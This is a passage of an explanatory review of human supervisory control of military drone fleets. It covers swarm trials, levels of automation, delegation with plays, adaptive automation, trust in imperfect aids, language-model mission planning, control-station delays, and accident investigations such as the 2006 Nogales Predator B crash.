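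These scores are less precise than five-second readings suggest. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for the visual part. This meant the score could not rise when the commander had too much to look at, although one of the two commanders rated looking as the largest part of the workload. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced missing readings with random values based on the good ones. They had also trained the software on a laboratory task in which people supervised a simulated aircraft, and workload detectors often fail when applied to a new task.

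Stress, by contrast, inflated the scores. The software estimated physical effort from heart rate and breathing, and at times it rated the commander on the 16th as physically overloaded while the commander was doing little physical work. This happened, for example, at 10:43, at the start of the longest overload. The total score was then only just above the threshold of 60, so a modest correction would have brought it below.

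About every ten minutes, the evaluator also asked the commanders to rate each part of their workload from 1 to 7. At 10:43 the commander's answers came to 39 out of 100, the second-lowest of the 13 totals that shift. Either the commander's rating was too low or the software's estimate was too high, and the trial had no third measure to check them against.

Adams and colleagues answered the question in their title with a plain yes. The commanders completed missions in bad weather and with unreliable equipment, which is more than most demonstrations show. But both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what an expert can do, and a soldier trained on a short course might do much worse.

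The figure of 100 is a total over a period. Fewer vehicles were active at any one moment, because many went back for batteries or were neutralised soon after launch. On the 16th, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched. With 30 simulated vehicles added, the number used after that came to 103. The researchers did not repeat the same mission with 25 or 50 vehicles, so the exercise cannot show whether the commander missed more with 100 than with a smaller swarm.

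### Demonstrations up to 2026

Another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), dealt with aircraft that lose contact with their commander. In trials at Yuma, Arizona, which DARPA announced in March 2019, one mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The aircraft divided the targets among themselves and continued the mission when they lost communications and satellite navigation. DARPA's announcement described what the aircraft did but gave no measurements of the commander's performance or workload. A low workload score for the period without communications would mean little, because the commander could not supervise the aircraft during that time.

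Manufacturers now offer systems that let one operator control several aircraft. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a claim made at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris by Dan Slasky, chief executive of the Israeli company Aeronautics, that one operator at one control station had flown several of the company's aircraft at the same time. The trials involved four aircraft, as did the Predator tests some two decades earlier. A buyer would need to know whether the operator was also searching the pictures from all four aircraft, and how many targets the operator found compared with someone who had only one aircraft.

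The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme is meant to work with many makes of vehicle. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, launched it as a prize challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a whole fleet (DIU, 2026). The companies go through increasingly difficult stages, and any that fails a stage drops out.

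Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of the autonomous warfare group, wanted people to command vehicles in plain language, without having to click through menus or program the vehicles' behaviour. They would state the effect they want, along with limits, timing and priorities. He also said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

Researchers could test that last requirement by stopping an exercise without warning, hiding the screens and asking the operator where the vehicles are, what they are doing and what they will do next. An operator can give a spoken order quickly but still be unsure how the software has interpreted it. "Watch the bridge until dark", for example, does not specify which aircraft should go, or whether one may leave early to refuel. The operator has to check the resulting plan, and the time this takes is part of the workload.

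On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Navy Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser as saying that the work is producing capabilities that "cut operator workload". The announcement included no figures to support this, but the Pentagon has promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. Until then, the programme is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, while MUSCIT, RoboLeader and the Tomahawk study, though small and old, remain more informative about how performance changes with the number of vehicles.

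### Counting tasks instead of vehicles

The MUSCIT team concluded that the number of vehicles is a poor measure of how much one operator can do. They argued for counting the tasks the mission requires and measuring the time each one takes, because vehicles differ so much in the work they create.

An operator with several vehicles can be less busy than an operator with one. Suppose one operator uses a single aircraft to follow a lorry through a town and has to watch the picture for 20 seconds in every 30. That operator would be busy for 67 per cent of the time. Another operator has four aircraft that carry supplies back and forth along a fixed route, and each needs a ten-second check every five minutes. That operator would be busy for 13 per cent of the time.

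Nehme and Cummings had already added up the operator's time for mixed fleets, but they counted it by vehicle. Counting it by task also includes work that belongs to no particular vehicle, such as answering the commander on the radio or reading instant messages, and work that involves several vehicles at once. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar approach, in which designers represent everything the operator must do as explicit tasks, which lets them track workload and progress and see how tasks pass between team members.

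Tasks, like requests from vehicles, can arrive close together, so a planner who counts tasks also has to record how long each one can wait.

Control stations can be organised in the same way. In *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012), one operator worked with three quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft to support a simulated resupply mission. The operator entered, changed and approved tasks, and the aircraft used a shared planning algorithm to divide them up. A fifth aircraft might have let the team finish the existing tasks sooner without giving the operator another one.

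The OFFSET results support the argument in two ways. On the 16th, the commander gave one order meant to send out nearly 60 vehicles, so a single task could cover many vehicles. On the 17th, network failures kept the swarm on the ground at the start of the shift. The commander eventually sent up two aircraft for a test flight in the wind, found that the display did not show the order, and went into the overload range while fixing the software fault. The commander's workload was higher then than at quieter times with dozens of vehicles.

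The number of vehicles still matters, because each one can create unplanned tasks. It can break down, run out of power or get in another's way, and somebody has to notice. The commander's longest overload on the 16th came from finding out which of many vehicles still worked. Even if each vehicle has a fault only once in ten hours, a fleet of 100 will have one every six minutes on average.

A force that buys a control station could write both measures into the contract. For example, it could require one operator to follow two moving vehicles, search a village and answer the radio, with a stated limit on missed targets, and then find out how many aircraft the job takes. This would be harder to meet than a requirement for "one operator to control four aircraft", which is easy to satisfy if three of them are circling, as they could be in the Predator tests.

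## Dividing tasks between operator and automation

Automating tasks frees an operator's time, but someone must first decide which tasks to automate and how much the machine may do without the operator's approval. Draper and colleagues traced how engineers' approach to this decision changed. At first, engineers automated what they could and left the rest to people. Later they used "Fitts lists", named after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which set out the tasks that people and machines each do better. By 2006, HFM-078 expected operators and machines to share tasks and to change the division during a mission.

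A Fitts list, which sets out what humans and machines each do better, is little help with a task that both the operator and the software can do. Software can plan a route faster than any operator, but the operator may know that friendly troops are about to fire artillery across it. The designer has to decide how to combine the operator's information with the software's planning, and how long the aircraft can wait while that happens.

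### One detour at four levels

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does, and how much it may decide, without asking the operator. Suppose one operator is supervising three aircraft, one of them on its way to the bridge. An air-defence radar switches on ahead of that aircraft, which will be in range in 90 seconds. The operator will be busy with another aircraft for the next 60 seconds. The software can work out a detour almost at once, so what happens next depends on what it may do without the operator's approval. The times in this table are illustrative.

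| Level | What happens | Operator's time | Aircraft turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine suggests | Software shows three detours, and the operator compares them and enters one | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Acts if approved | Software shows one detour, and the operator checks it and presses a button | 12 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Acts unless vetoed | Software announces a detour and flies it after 15 seconds unless the operator objects | Up to 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
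| Acts and reports | Software turns the aircraft and leaves a message | 5 seconds, later | Almost no time |

If the automation only suggests a detour, the aircraft stays in range for ten seconds before it turns, but the operator knows why it is now going north and how much battery the detour will use.

If the operator takes 12 seconds to approve the detour, the aircraft avoids the radar with 18 seconds to spare. Twelve seconds is long enough to check that the line on the map avoids the radar, but probably too short to work out whether the aircraft can still get home. After approving fifty good detours, an operator may stop checking even the map.

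The veto saves more time, but in this case it gave the operator no control. The operator was busy for the whole 15 seconds, and the software could not distinguish consent from a failure to look. A window of 75 seconds would give the operator 15 seconds to look and leave 15 to spare. The designer therefore has to base the window on both how long operators are typically busy and how long the decision takes.

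Automation that acts and then reports takes the least of the operator's time and protects the aircraft best. But until operators read the report, they are wrong about the flight's current state and may promise a commander photographs by a time the aircraft can no longer meet.

Draper and colleagues thought high levels of automation suited rigid tasks in which the system was unlikely to fail, but advised against using them for command decisions in changing circumstances. Flying round a known radar is a fairly rigid task, whereas deciding whether the bridge is still worth the trip is a command decision. Both decisions arise from the same event, and a careless designer could automate them together.

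### Why one scale is too coarse

The American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation levels in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. The scale mostly describes who chooses and who acts. It largely leaves out who does the earlier work, such as noticing a radar and understanding that it is a threat before choosing a detour.

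In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The level of automation can differ from stage to stage. For the detour, the stages are detecting the radar, working out its range, choosing a route and flying it.

Two control stations that both ask for approval before changing a route are at the same level on a single scale of automation, even if one detects radars itself and the other waits for the operator to mark them on the map. The operator who marks radars has to keep watch for them all day, while the other operator may never learn of a radar that the detector missed.

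The stage a designer automates also matters. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in 2014. More automation generally improved routine performance and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. For the detour, this suggests that drawing the radar's range on the map is safer than recommending a route, if the operator has time to choose one.

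HFM-170's final report compares methods of control in another way, by weighing the attention each demands from the operator against the scope of the work it gets done. Steering by hand takes all of an operator's attention and moves one aircraft. If an order to search a valley takes one minute to give and keeps three aircraft usefully busy for half an hour, the operator gets 90 aircraft-minutes of work for one minute of attention. A system that plans every turn but needs the operator to approve each one is highly automated, yet it compares badly because each approval produces only one turn.

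### Delegating with plays

Commanders usually vary how closely they control their subordinates. For example, they tell an experienced subordinate simply to watch a bridge, but give a new subordinate detailed instructions. Miller and Parasuraman (2003), in *Who's in charge*, argued that supervisory control of robots lacked this flexibility and proposed modelling it on how people delegate to each other. A delegation interface lets the operator choose how much detail to give when handing over a task.

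The usual building block is the "play", a term from team sports. It is a named pattern of behaviour that the operator and the software both know in advance. For the bridge, a play might work like this:

1. The operator selects "watch a point" and marks the bridge.
2. The software fills in the rest from its defaults. It assigns the two nearest aircraft, sets their height and works out when each must leave to recharge.
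3. The operator looks at the plan and changes what matters, for example by keeping both aircraft west of the river and releasing one for another job.
4. The software replans within those limits and flies the result.
5. If a lorry drives off the bridge, the operator can take one camera by hand while the other aircraft continues the play.

An operator in a hurry can stop after the first step and accept the defaults. That saves the most work but leaves the most to the software, so the operator will be less sure what the aircraft will do. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) expected operators who could adjust how much they delegated to have better situation awareness, a steadier workload and a more accurate sense of when to use the automation.

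British researchers developed a more formal arrangement for fighter pilots, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which treats each division of work as a contract. It has six settings. In the first, the pilot does the task alone. In the next four, the computer advises when asked, advises unprompted, acts once the pilot authorises it, or acts unless the pilot revokes the action. In the last, it acts automatically, though the pilot can still interrupt. For example, a crew could let the aircraft dodge a missile automatically, require authorisation for a change of route and keep weapons under the pilot's command. Draper and colleagues valued the contracts because the computer takes on responsibility for a task while the operator keeps authority over it.

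A crew that agrees on its contracts before take-off is less likely to be surprised by the machine in flight. However, a contract covers only the situations its writers foresaw, so an aircraft might dodge a missile by flying over a city without breaching it.

### Testing delegation

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays with RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, set points for the robots to visit, or do both. The robots' automation followed simple, fixed rules.

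In the first experiment, the delegation interface increased the number of successful missions and shortened them when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. This second result is the main evidence for flexibility, because it suggests that operators used manual control to correct plays that did not quite fit the situation.

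The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract orders could be and whether one order could apply to several robots. Flexible interfaces helped participants with four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight, perhaps because operators no longer had time to choose among the extra options. Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, modelled this trade-off between flexible control and mental workload using the same game. Because the opposing team also grew, the experiment cannot show whether the difficulty came from supervising more robots or facing more opponents.

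The US Army used delegation in flight with DELCON (Delegation Control), one of HFM-170's technology demonstrations. The Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate built a control station on which one operator called plays by voice. Each play started a set of default actions for every vehicle and sensor involved, and the operator could monitor its progress and change it while it ran. The Army demonstrated the system at Fort Ord, California, in 2009 in a mission to support troops under fire.

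The demonstration showed that the method could work outside a simulator. The evidence that plays reduced workload and improved situation awareness came from earlier simulations, in which researchers could repeat missions and compare plays with other controls. Voice commands could be slower than a menu if the vehicle was noisy or the speaker was tired.

Plays later became the basis for commanding much larger groups, such as the OFFSET swarm, whose commander ordered plays called "tactics". According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Smart Information Flow Technologies, where Christopher Miller had worked on delegation, developed the swarm's virtual-reality interface.

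### Automation that changes by itself

An overloaded operator may have no time to delegate. Adaptive automation takes over or returns tasks as the situation or the operator's workload changes. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, linked delegation to adaptive automation by letting the operator decide in advance what the machine may take over and when.

Designers have used several kinds of trigger to increase automation. A mission event, such as a missile launch, can start a defensive action. Software can monitor the operator's performance and step in when they miss radio calls, or it can respond to heart, eye or brain signals. It can also predict a busy period from the mission plan. For the aircraft near the radar, the software might normally need the operator's approval for a detour, but after the operator has missed two calls, it would make the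 detour unless they vetoed it.

In 2009 Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested a performance trigger in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets in pictures from uninhabited aircraft, planned routes for ground vehicles, answered the radio and looked for changes on a map. One version gave them automatic target recognition throughout. An adaptive version switched it on only when a participant noticed too few map changes. Participants did better with either version than without help, and they noticed more changes and had a lower workload with the adaptive version than with the constant one.

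The software could do this because the researchers had planted the map changes and knew how many each participant had missed. On a real mission, nobody would know how many changes an operator had missed. A force would have to use something it can measure, such as slow replies to messages, but an operator may reply slowly because they are thinking or have rightly decided that the message can wait.

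The main objection to adaptive automation is that it can switch modes without the operator noticing. An operator who believes that the aircraft will wait for approval may put off reviewing a proposed detour, and the aircraft may then turn because the software has switched to acting unless the operator vetoes it. When the automation stops doing a task, the task may go undone because the operator thinks the automation is still doing it. Draper and colleagues considered it critical that users understand which mode the automation is in.

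Clearly announcing a change helps, but it interrupts an operator who is already overloaded. The software can also switch back and forth, taking a task until performance recovers and then returning it, after which performance drops again. Designers can reduce this by requiring a sustained recovery before the software returns the task, or by letting the operator refuse the change.

Another solution is to let the operator change the level of automation, which researchers call adaptable automation. Brian Kidwell, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues compared this with automatic adjustment in 2012, in a simulation of one person supervising several vehicles. Participants either set the level themselves or had the software adjust it according to their performance on four types of task. Those who set it themselves noticed more changes in the scene and were more confident in their decisions, but their workload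 was higher.

Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found a different effect on workload the same year. Their 36 participants ran a simulated industrial-type process for four hours, and no arrangement clearly produced better performance. Participants who switched the automation themselves managed it more actively and were more confident. Those whose automation changed in response to their performance reported higher workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because a lapse had visible consequences. The task did not involve vehicles, so the results offer little evidence of how many vehicles an operator could supervise, but they suggest that switching by hand is not necessarily more tiring.

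A reasonable compromise would let operators choose the level of automation during normal work and reserve automatic changes for types of emergency agreed beforehand. Operators have to notice that they are overloaded before they can ask for help, which may take too long in an emergency such as a missile attack.

### When the advice is wrong

Most of these experiments used automation that worked, but the second RoboLeader experiment examined what happens when it fails. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had participants manage four simulated ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, the US Army's route-planning agent. Participants also looked for targets in the robots' video, answered messages and watched gauges.

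The agent's advice was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants (it recommended changing a route that needed no change) and mostly misses for others (it gave no warning of a problem). Each of the four combinations had ten people, too few to estimate small differences between them reliably.

The type of error affected the tasks that required visual search: finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, a conference paper on the experiment, also reports that participants with better spatial ability found more targets and edited routes better. Those with better control of their attention did better overall, especially on the messages and gauges.

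Misses and false alarms create different work for the operator. When an agent tends to miss problems, the operator has to keep searching the map for them, which leaves less time for the video. When it tends to raise false alarms, the operator can leave the map alone until an alert arrives but has to check each alert. After enough false alarms, some operators stop checking. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found in a 2007 laboratory experiment that false alarms harmed performance more overall than misses did, because people responded more slowly to alerts and were less willing to assume that no alert meant no problem.

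False alarms and misses can also affect people differently. In a US Army simulation that ended in 2008, participants acted as a vehicle's gunner while operating a robot and received imperfect cues about possible targets. Those with good control of their attention suffered more from false alarms, while those with poor control suffered more from misses.

A likely explanation is that the two groups trusted the cues differently. Overtrust means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust means relying on it less. People who find it hard to divide their attention may overtrust the cues, leaving the search to the machine and failing to see what it misses. People who divide their attention well may come to undertrust the cues after several false alarms, decide they can do better alone, and ignore the correct cues too. If so, adjusting an alarm to suit the average operator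 could make it worse for both groups.

How reliable an aid has to be depends on the job. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated from earlier studies that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time may be worse than none. RoboLeader at 60 per cent reliability was below that threshold. Even at 90 per cent, an agent that advises on 50 routes a day would be wrong on five of them, and the operator would not know which ones.

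The third RoboLeader experiment again used automation that worked correctly, and varied how much the agent helped. Participants had to surround moving targets with a team of robots, which meant changing the robots' routes often. With any amount of help, they performed better and reported lower workload than when they worked by hand. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments*, participants managed routes for their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and an uninhabited aircraft while watching for threats. They detected more threats when RoboLeader handled some or all of the routing.

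### Taking back control

Overtrust does most harm when the automation fails and the operator has to take over. Draper and colleagues warned that supervisors can "fall out" of the control loop and struggle to get back in. When an aircraft suddenly needs manual control, the operator has to notice the failure, find out where the aircraft is and what the software was doing, choose an action and carry it out, possibly with rusty flying skills.

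Suppose an operator needs 25 seconds to take over from the automation if they have been monitoring the vehicle, and 60 seconds if they have not. Either is fast enough for an aircraft that can circle safely, but too slow for a ground vehicle heading for a ditch, so the designer has to make the ground vehicle stop by itself.

Draper and colleagues recommended that automation carry out tasks the way operators would, particularly where operators may need to override it. An autopilot that saves 3 per cent of its battery by taking a strange path through a valley may not be worth having if the operator needs an extra half minute to understand it. They also wanted the display to show the automation's next planned action, so that the operator would not have to work it out during an emergency.

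### Giving the operator reasons

If operators accept bad advice because they cannot tell it from good, an agent might help by explaining its recommendations. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, using a simulated convoy of three vehicles. The agent, RoboLeader, recommended route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group of participants saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason, such as fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it.

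When participants had little information of their own, those who saw the agent's reason for a recommendation accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw no reason. Adding the age of the report made performance worse again. Participants had little basis for deciding whether an hour-old report of fog was still true, so some apparently just did what the agent recommended.

In a more encouraging 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed a mixed group of uninhabited vehicles with an agent that offered two plans for each mission and sometimes ranked the wrong one first. Showing the agent's reasons improved participants' choices, and adding its predictions and how uncertain they were improved them further, both without increasing workload.

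The two results are compatible if the effect of extra information depends on whether it helps the operator decide. A prediction that a vehicle will arrive ten minutes late under one plan helps the operator choose between two plans. The age of a weather report helps only if the operator knows how quickly fog clears. Designers should therefore test each added line of explanation by mixing in deliberately bad recommendations and measuring how often operators reject them. If designers instead ask whether operators like the explanation or trust the agent more, they could end up favoring a display that makes bad advice more persuasive.

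Such tests have rarely been done outside the laboratory. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited application to real operations.

### Orders in plain language

Language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, now let an operator delegate without a fixed list of plays. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one typed sentence into a mission for up to five small aircraft. An operator might write that one of the houses could be on fire. A language model then finds the houses on an old aerial map and marks points to inspect. Conventional software divides the points among the aircraft, and a smaller model looks for fire in the pictures each one takes. The operator sees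 the points before launch and later receives the locations and pictures of possible incidents.

In October 2026 the team reported results from 255 simulated missions using current models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The aircraft found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of them (95.7 per cent). In five of the 11 failures, the model had put no inspection point near the incident. In the other six, an aircraft flew over the incident but the model checking the pictures did not report it.

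The operator's order stays the same length however many aircraft fly, so giving it takes very little attention relative to the scope of the task. Checking the pictures afterwards takes more. A typical mission returned 37 pictures, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57 per cent of them showed the incident. At ten seconds a picture, an operator would need about six minutes to check all 37, nearly as long as the flight took with three aircraft.

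No human operators took part. The orders were fixed in advance, the aircraft flew without wind or battery limits, and the researchers tuned the picture-checking on the same maps they used for the test. The results therefore measure how well the software carries out a clear order. They don't show whether an operator would notice the missing inspection point before launch. Sautenkov and colleagues plan to compare typed orders with manual planning on planning time, workload and error detection.

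In an early prototype, the language model wrote its own program for sending out the aircraft, and one model silently changed the scale of the coordinates, which shifted every route. The team then gave that step to fixed software. This divides the work between two kinds of automation and spares the operator from having to look for a mistake that would be hard to see in any single route.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, restrict the language model further. In their company's system, the language model translates the operator's intent into a precise internal form and helps people review evidence. Other specialised models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and physics software or another validated method makes the final decision. The person sets the aims and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system.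 Like PACT, the design limits the machine's authority beforehand, but in this system software enforces the limits at every step.

The company's system has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This figure describes the software's capacity, not an operator's. Its strongest measured results come from aerodynamic simulation and tracking objects in space.

A rules engine can reject a route that enters forbidden airspace or uses too much fuel, but it cannot check whether the route goes to the place the operator meant. If the map shows two bridges and the software picks the wrong one, the plan may still satisfy every limit, and the operator has to catch the mistake by reading the plan before the aircraft leave.

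## Control station displays, delays and alerts

An operator can correct automation only if the control station shows what the vehicle is doing. Pilots on board hear the engine change pitch, feel the aircraft sink and see the ground in their peripheral vision. When they move the stick, the aircraft responds at once. Remote operators lose nearly all of this. In 2006, Draper and colleagues observed that operators got almost all their information about the vehicle by sight.

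Distance has advantages besides safety. As Draper and colleagues pointed out, a crew on the ground may have better data links and more sources of information than a crew in the air, and so could have greater situation awareness. To benefit, the crew needs a station that filters and combines the information so they can take it in quickly.

### A narrow view and a late picture

If the aircraft sent to the bridge has a camera with a 30-degree field of view, its picture from 100 metres away covers a strip about 54 metres wide. The operator cannot see a lorry 40 metres to the left of the centre, although a person standing in the camera's place would notice it move. Draper and colleagues called this a "keyhole perspective" and warned that it could make operators' decisions worse.

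A wider lens shows more of the scene but in less detail. At a distance of 100 metres, a 120-degree lens covers a width of about 346 metres. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a person half a metre across takes up about three pixels, compared with 18 through a 30-degree lens. The operator can instead turn a narrow-view camera from side to side, but then has to remember what was in each view and which way the camera is pointing. On a ground vehicle, a driver who forgets that the camera is turned to the left may steer into a ditch that the camera didn't show.

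Delay also makes steering harder. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft. The video takes as long to come back, so the operator sees the effect of moving the stick almost half a second later at best. Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through relay stations can increase the total delay to more than a second.

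Even short delays can make control slower and less accurate. In 1993, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people point at targets on a screen with a mouse. A lag of 225 milliseconds lengthened each movement by 64 per cent and more than tripled the number of errors. An operator who corrects a vehicle's drift and sees no change tends to correct it again. Both corrections then take effect and the vehicle swings too far the other way. Operators can learn to make a small movement and wait for the result, which works for a bomb-disposal robot but not for an aircraft about to touch down. A varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one because the operator cannot learn how long to wait.

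Suppose a ground vehicle is travelling at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres a second. The picture is 0.4 seconds old when the driver sees it, and a command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. If the driver needs one second to see a crater and press the brake, the vehicle travels 16 metres before the brakes start to work, compared with 10 metres if the driver were on board.

Designers have three usual remedies:

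- **Prediction.** Software calculates where the vehicle is by now and draws it there on the screen. This helps with the vehicle's own movement, but cannot show a soldier who stepped into the road 0.3 seconds ago.
- **Waypoints.** The operator marks a point 200 metres ahead and the vehicle steers itself there. The delay now affects only the operator's decisions, which are less urgent than steering corrections.
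- **Local automation.** The vehicle brakes for the crater by itself. It needs sensors that can recognise a crater, and it may also stop for tall grass.

With waypoints and local automation, the vehicle makes fast corrections itself, so the control link does not delay them. The Reaper's automatic landing works the same way, which is why one squadron can now land the aircraft over a satellite link.

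### Accidents and their causes

In 2006 Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable published an analysis of 221 mishaps involving US military uninhabited aircraft between 1994 and 2003. They sorted the causes in each mishap report into four levels: the operator's actions, the conditions that made a mistake more likely (such as a confusing display), supervision, and the wider organisation. They tested statistically which conditions tended to accompany operators' errors.

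| Service | Mishaps | Involving human factors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 43 | 34 | 79% |
| Army | 51 | 20 | 39% |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 127 | 79 | 62% |
| All | 221 | 133 | 60% |

Slips in handling the aircraft were more common in the Air Force, and deliberate breaches of the rules were more common in the Army. Air Force errors were associated with operators' technology and with problems of attention and thinking, while Army errors were associated with organisational processes, crew coordination and operators' state of mind. A better display would therefore probably have prevented more of the Air Force's accidents than the Army's.

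These percentages are shares of accidents, not accidents per flying hour, so they cannot be used to rank the services by safety. A service whose engines often failed would have a low percentage of accidents involving human factors even if its operators made many mistakes. The services also flew different aircraft. In 2004 Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration found that human factors played a part in about a fifth of accidents with the Army's Shadow and about two-thirds of those with the Air Force's Predator.

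### The lever at Nogales

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. General Atomics, which made the aircraft, supplied the pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent pointed the camera from the second. Either console could control the aircraft, and one lever changed function when control switched between them.

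| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel off | Iris locked |
| Back | Propeller blades turned edge-on to reduce drag | Iris closes |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

The first console had failed to connect before take-off. A technician swapped circuit cards between the two consoles, which seemed to solve the problem. The station's log listed 16 earlier lockups (frozen screens) since December 2005.

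1. The pilot took over at 03:00. Soon afterwards, by the pilot's account, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot decided to switch to the second console, and the agent sitting there left the station.
2. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles, with a pilot in each seat. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use it.
3. At 03:32:57 control passed to the second console. Its lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
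4. Four seconds later an engine warning appeared on a lower screen. An alarm sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite link.
5. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but not why. Running on its battery, the aircraft switched off some equipment, including its satellite link and the transponder that identified it to air traffic control.
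6. The crew concluded that the second console had frozen as well. They switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would climb and fly a programmed route, as it was meant to do when it lost contact. Without an engine it could only descend, and it soon dropped out of radio range behind the terrain.
7. The pilot's instructor arrived from another building and saw that the levers were wrong, but nobody could regain contact. The aircraft hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

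The station received data for just over two minutes after the switch. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the failure had been quickly recognisable. But engine readings did not normally appear on the second console's main display, because a camera operator does not need them. They appeared on the lower screen among several other highlighted warnings, which were not ranked by urgency.

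The investigators named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator but only 27 on the Predator B, and had not completed the training modules on handing over control. Customs and Border Protection had allowed the pilot to fly only if an instructor was in the control station.

A better-trained pilot would probably have matched the levers, but the design allowed one forgotten step to stop the engine. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had also shut down after a switch between consoles, but that crew restarted it.

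The NTSB recommended changes to prevent accidental shutdowns, and separate warnings for engine failure and frozen consoles, ranked by urgency. One proposal after the crash was to block the transfer of control between consoles whenever their levers were in different positions. This would have prevented the shutdown, but crews usually switch consoles because one has failed, so the station would also have to show immediately which lever was in the wrong position. In October 2007 the investigators were still waiting for details of the change.

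### After Nogales

A lock on transfers between consoles would not prevent every accidental shutdown. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes an August 2006 crash at Creech Air Force Base in which the pilot, while raising the landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and turned off the engine. In April 2012, the operator of a Reaper in the Seychelles cut off the fuel by moving the same kind of lever as at Nogales. Neither shutdown resulted from a transfer between consoles. To prevent such shutdowns, a designer could put the engine cut-off under a guard, give it a different shape, or make the software require confirmation in flight.

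Some faults persisted because designers kept building on old stations. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, wrote that several problems identified almost a decade earlier remained in many stations. They also cited 2012 figures of 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for the US Air Force's Global Hawk, Predator and Reaper combined, compared with 3.03 for its whole fleet. Engine failures and broken links contributed to the difference, so displays alone do not explain it.

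Newer Reaper stations have larger screens and simpler menus. Engines, autopilots and training have changed as well, so a fall in the accident rate would not show how much the screens contributed.

Human error remains common in more recent accident records. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the three years before. Flying hours had fallen, so operators may have been out of practice. Investigators cited human factors in 42 (55 per cent) of 77 accidents involving medium and large uninhabited aircraft in the twelve years to 2024. Tvaryanas and colleagues had found a similar share, 60 per cent, but nine bodies investigated the later accidents, which involved different aircraft, so the two figures do not show a trend.

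### Putting information where the operator looks

Most stations show a map and a video, and the operator has to work out how the two correspond. A linked display does part of this by outlining on the map the ground in the camera's view. In some stations the operator can also click on the map to point the camera there.

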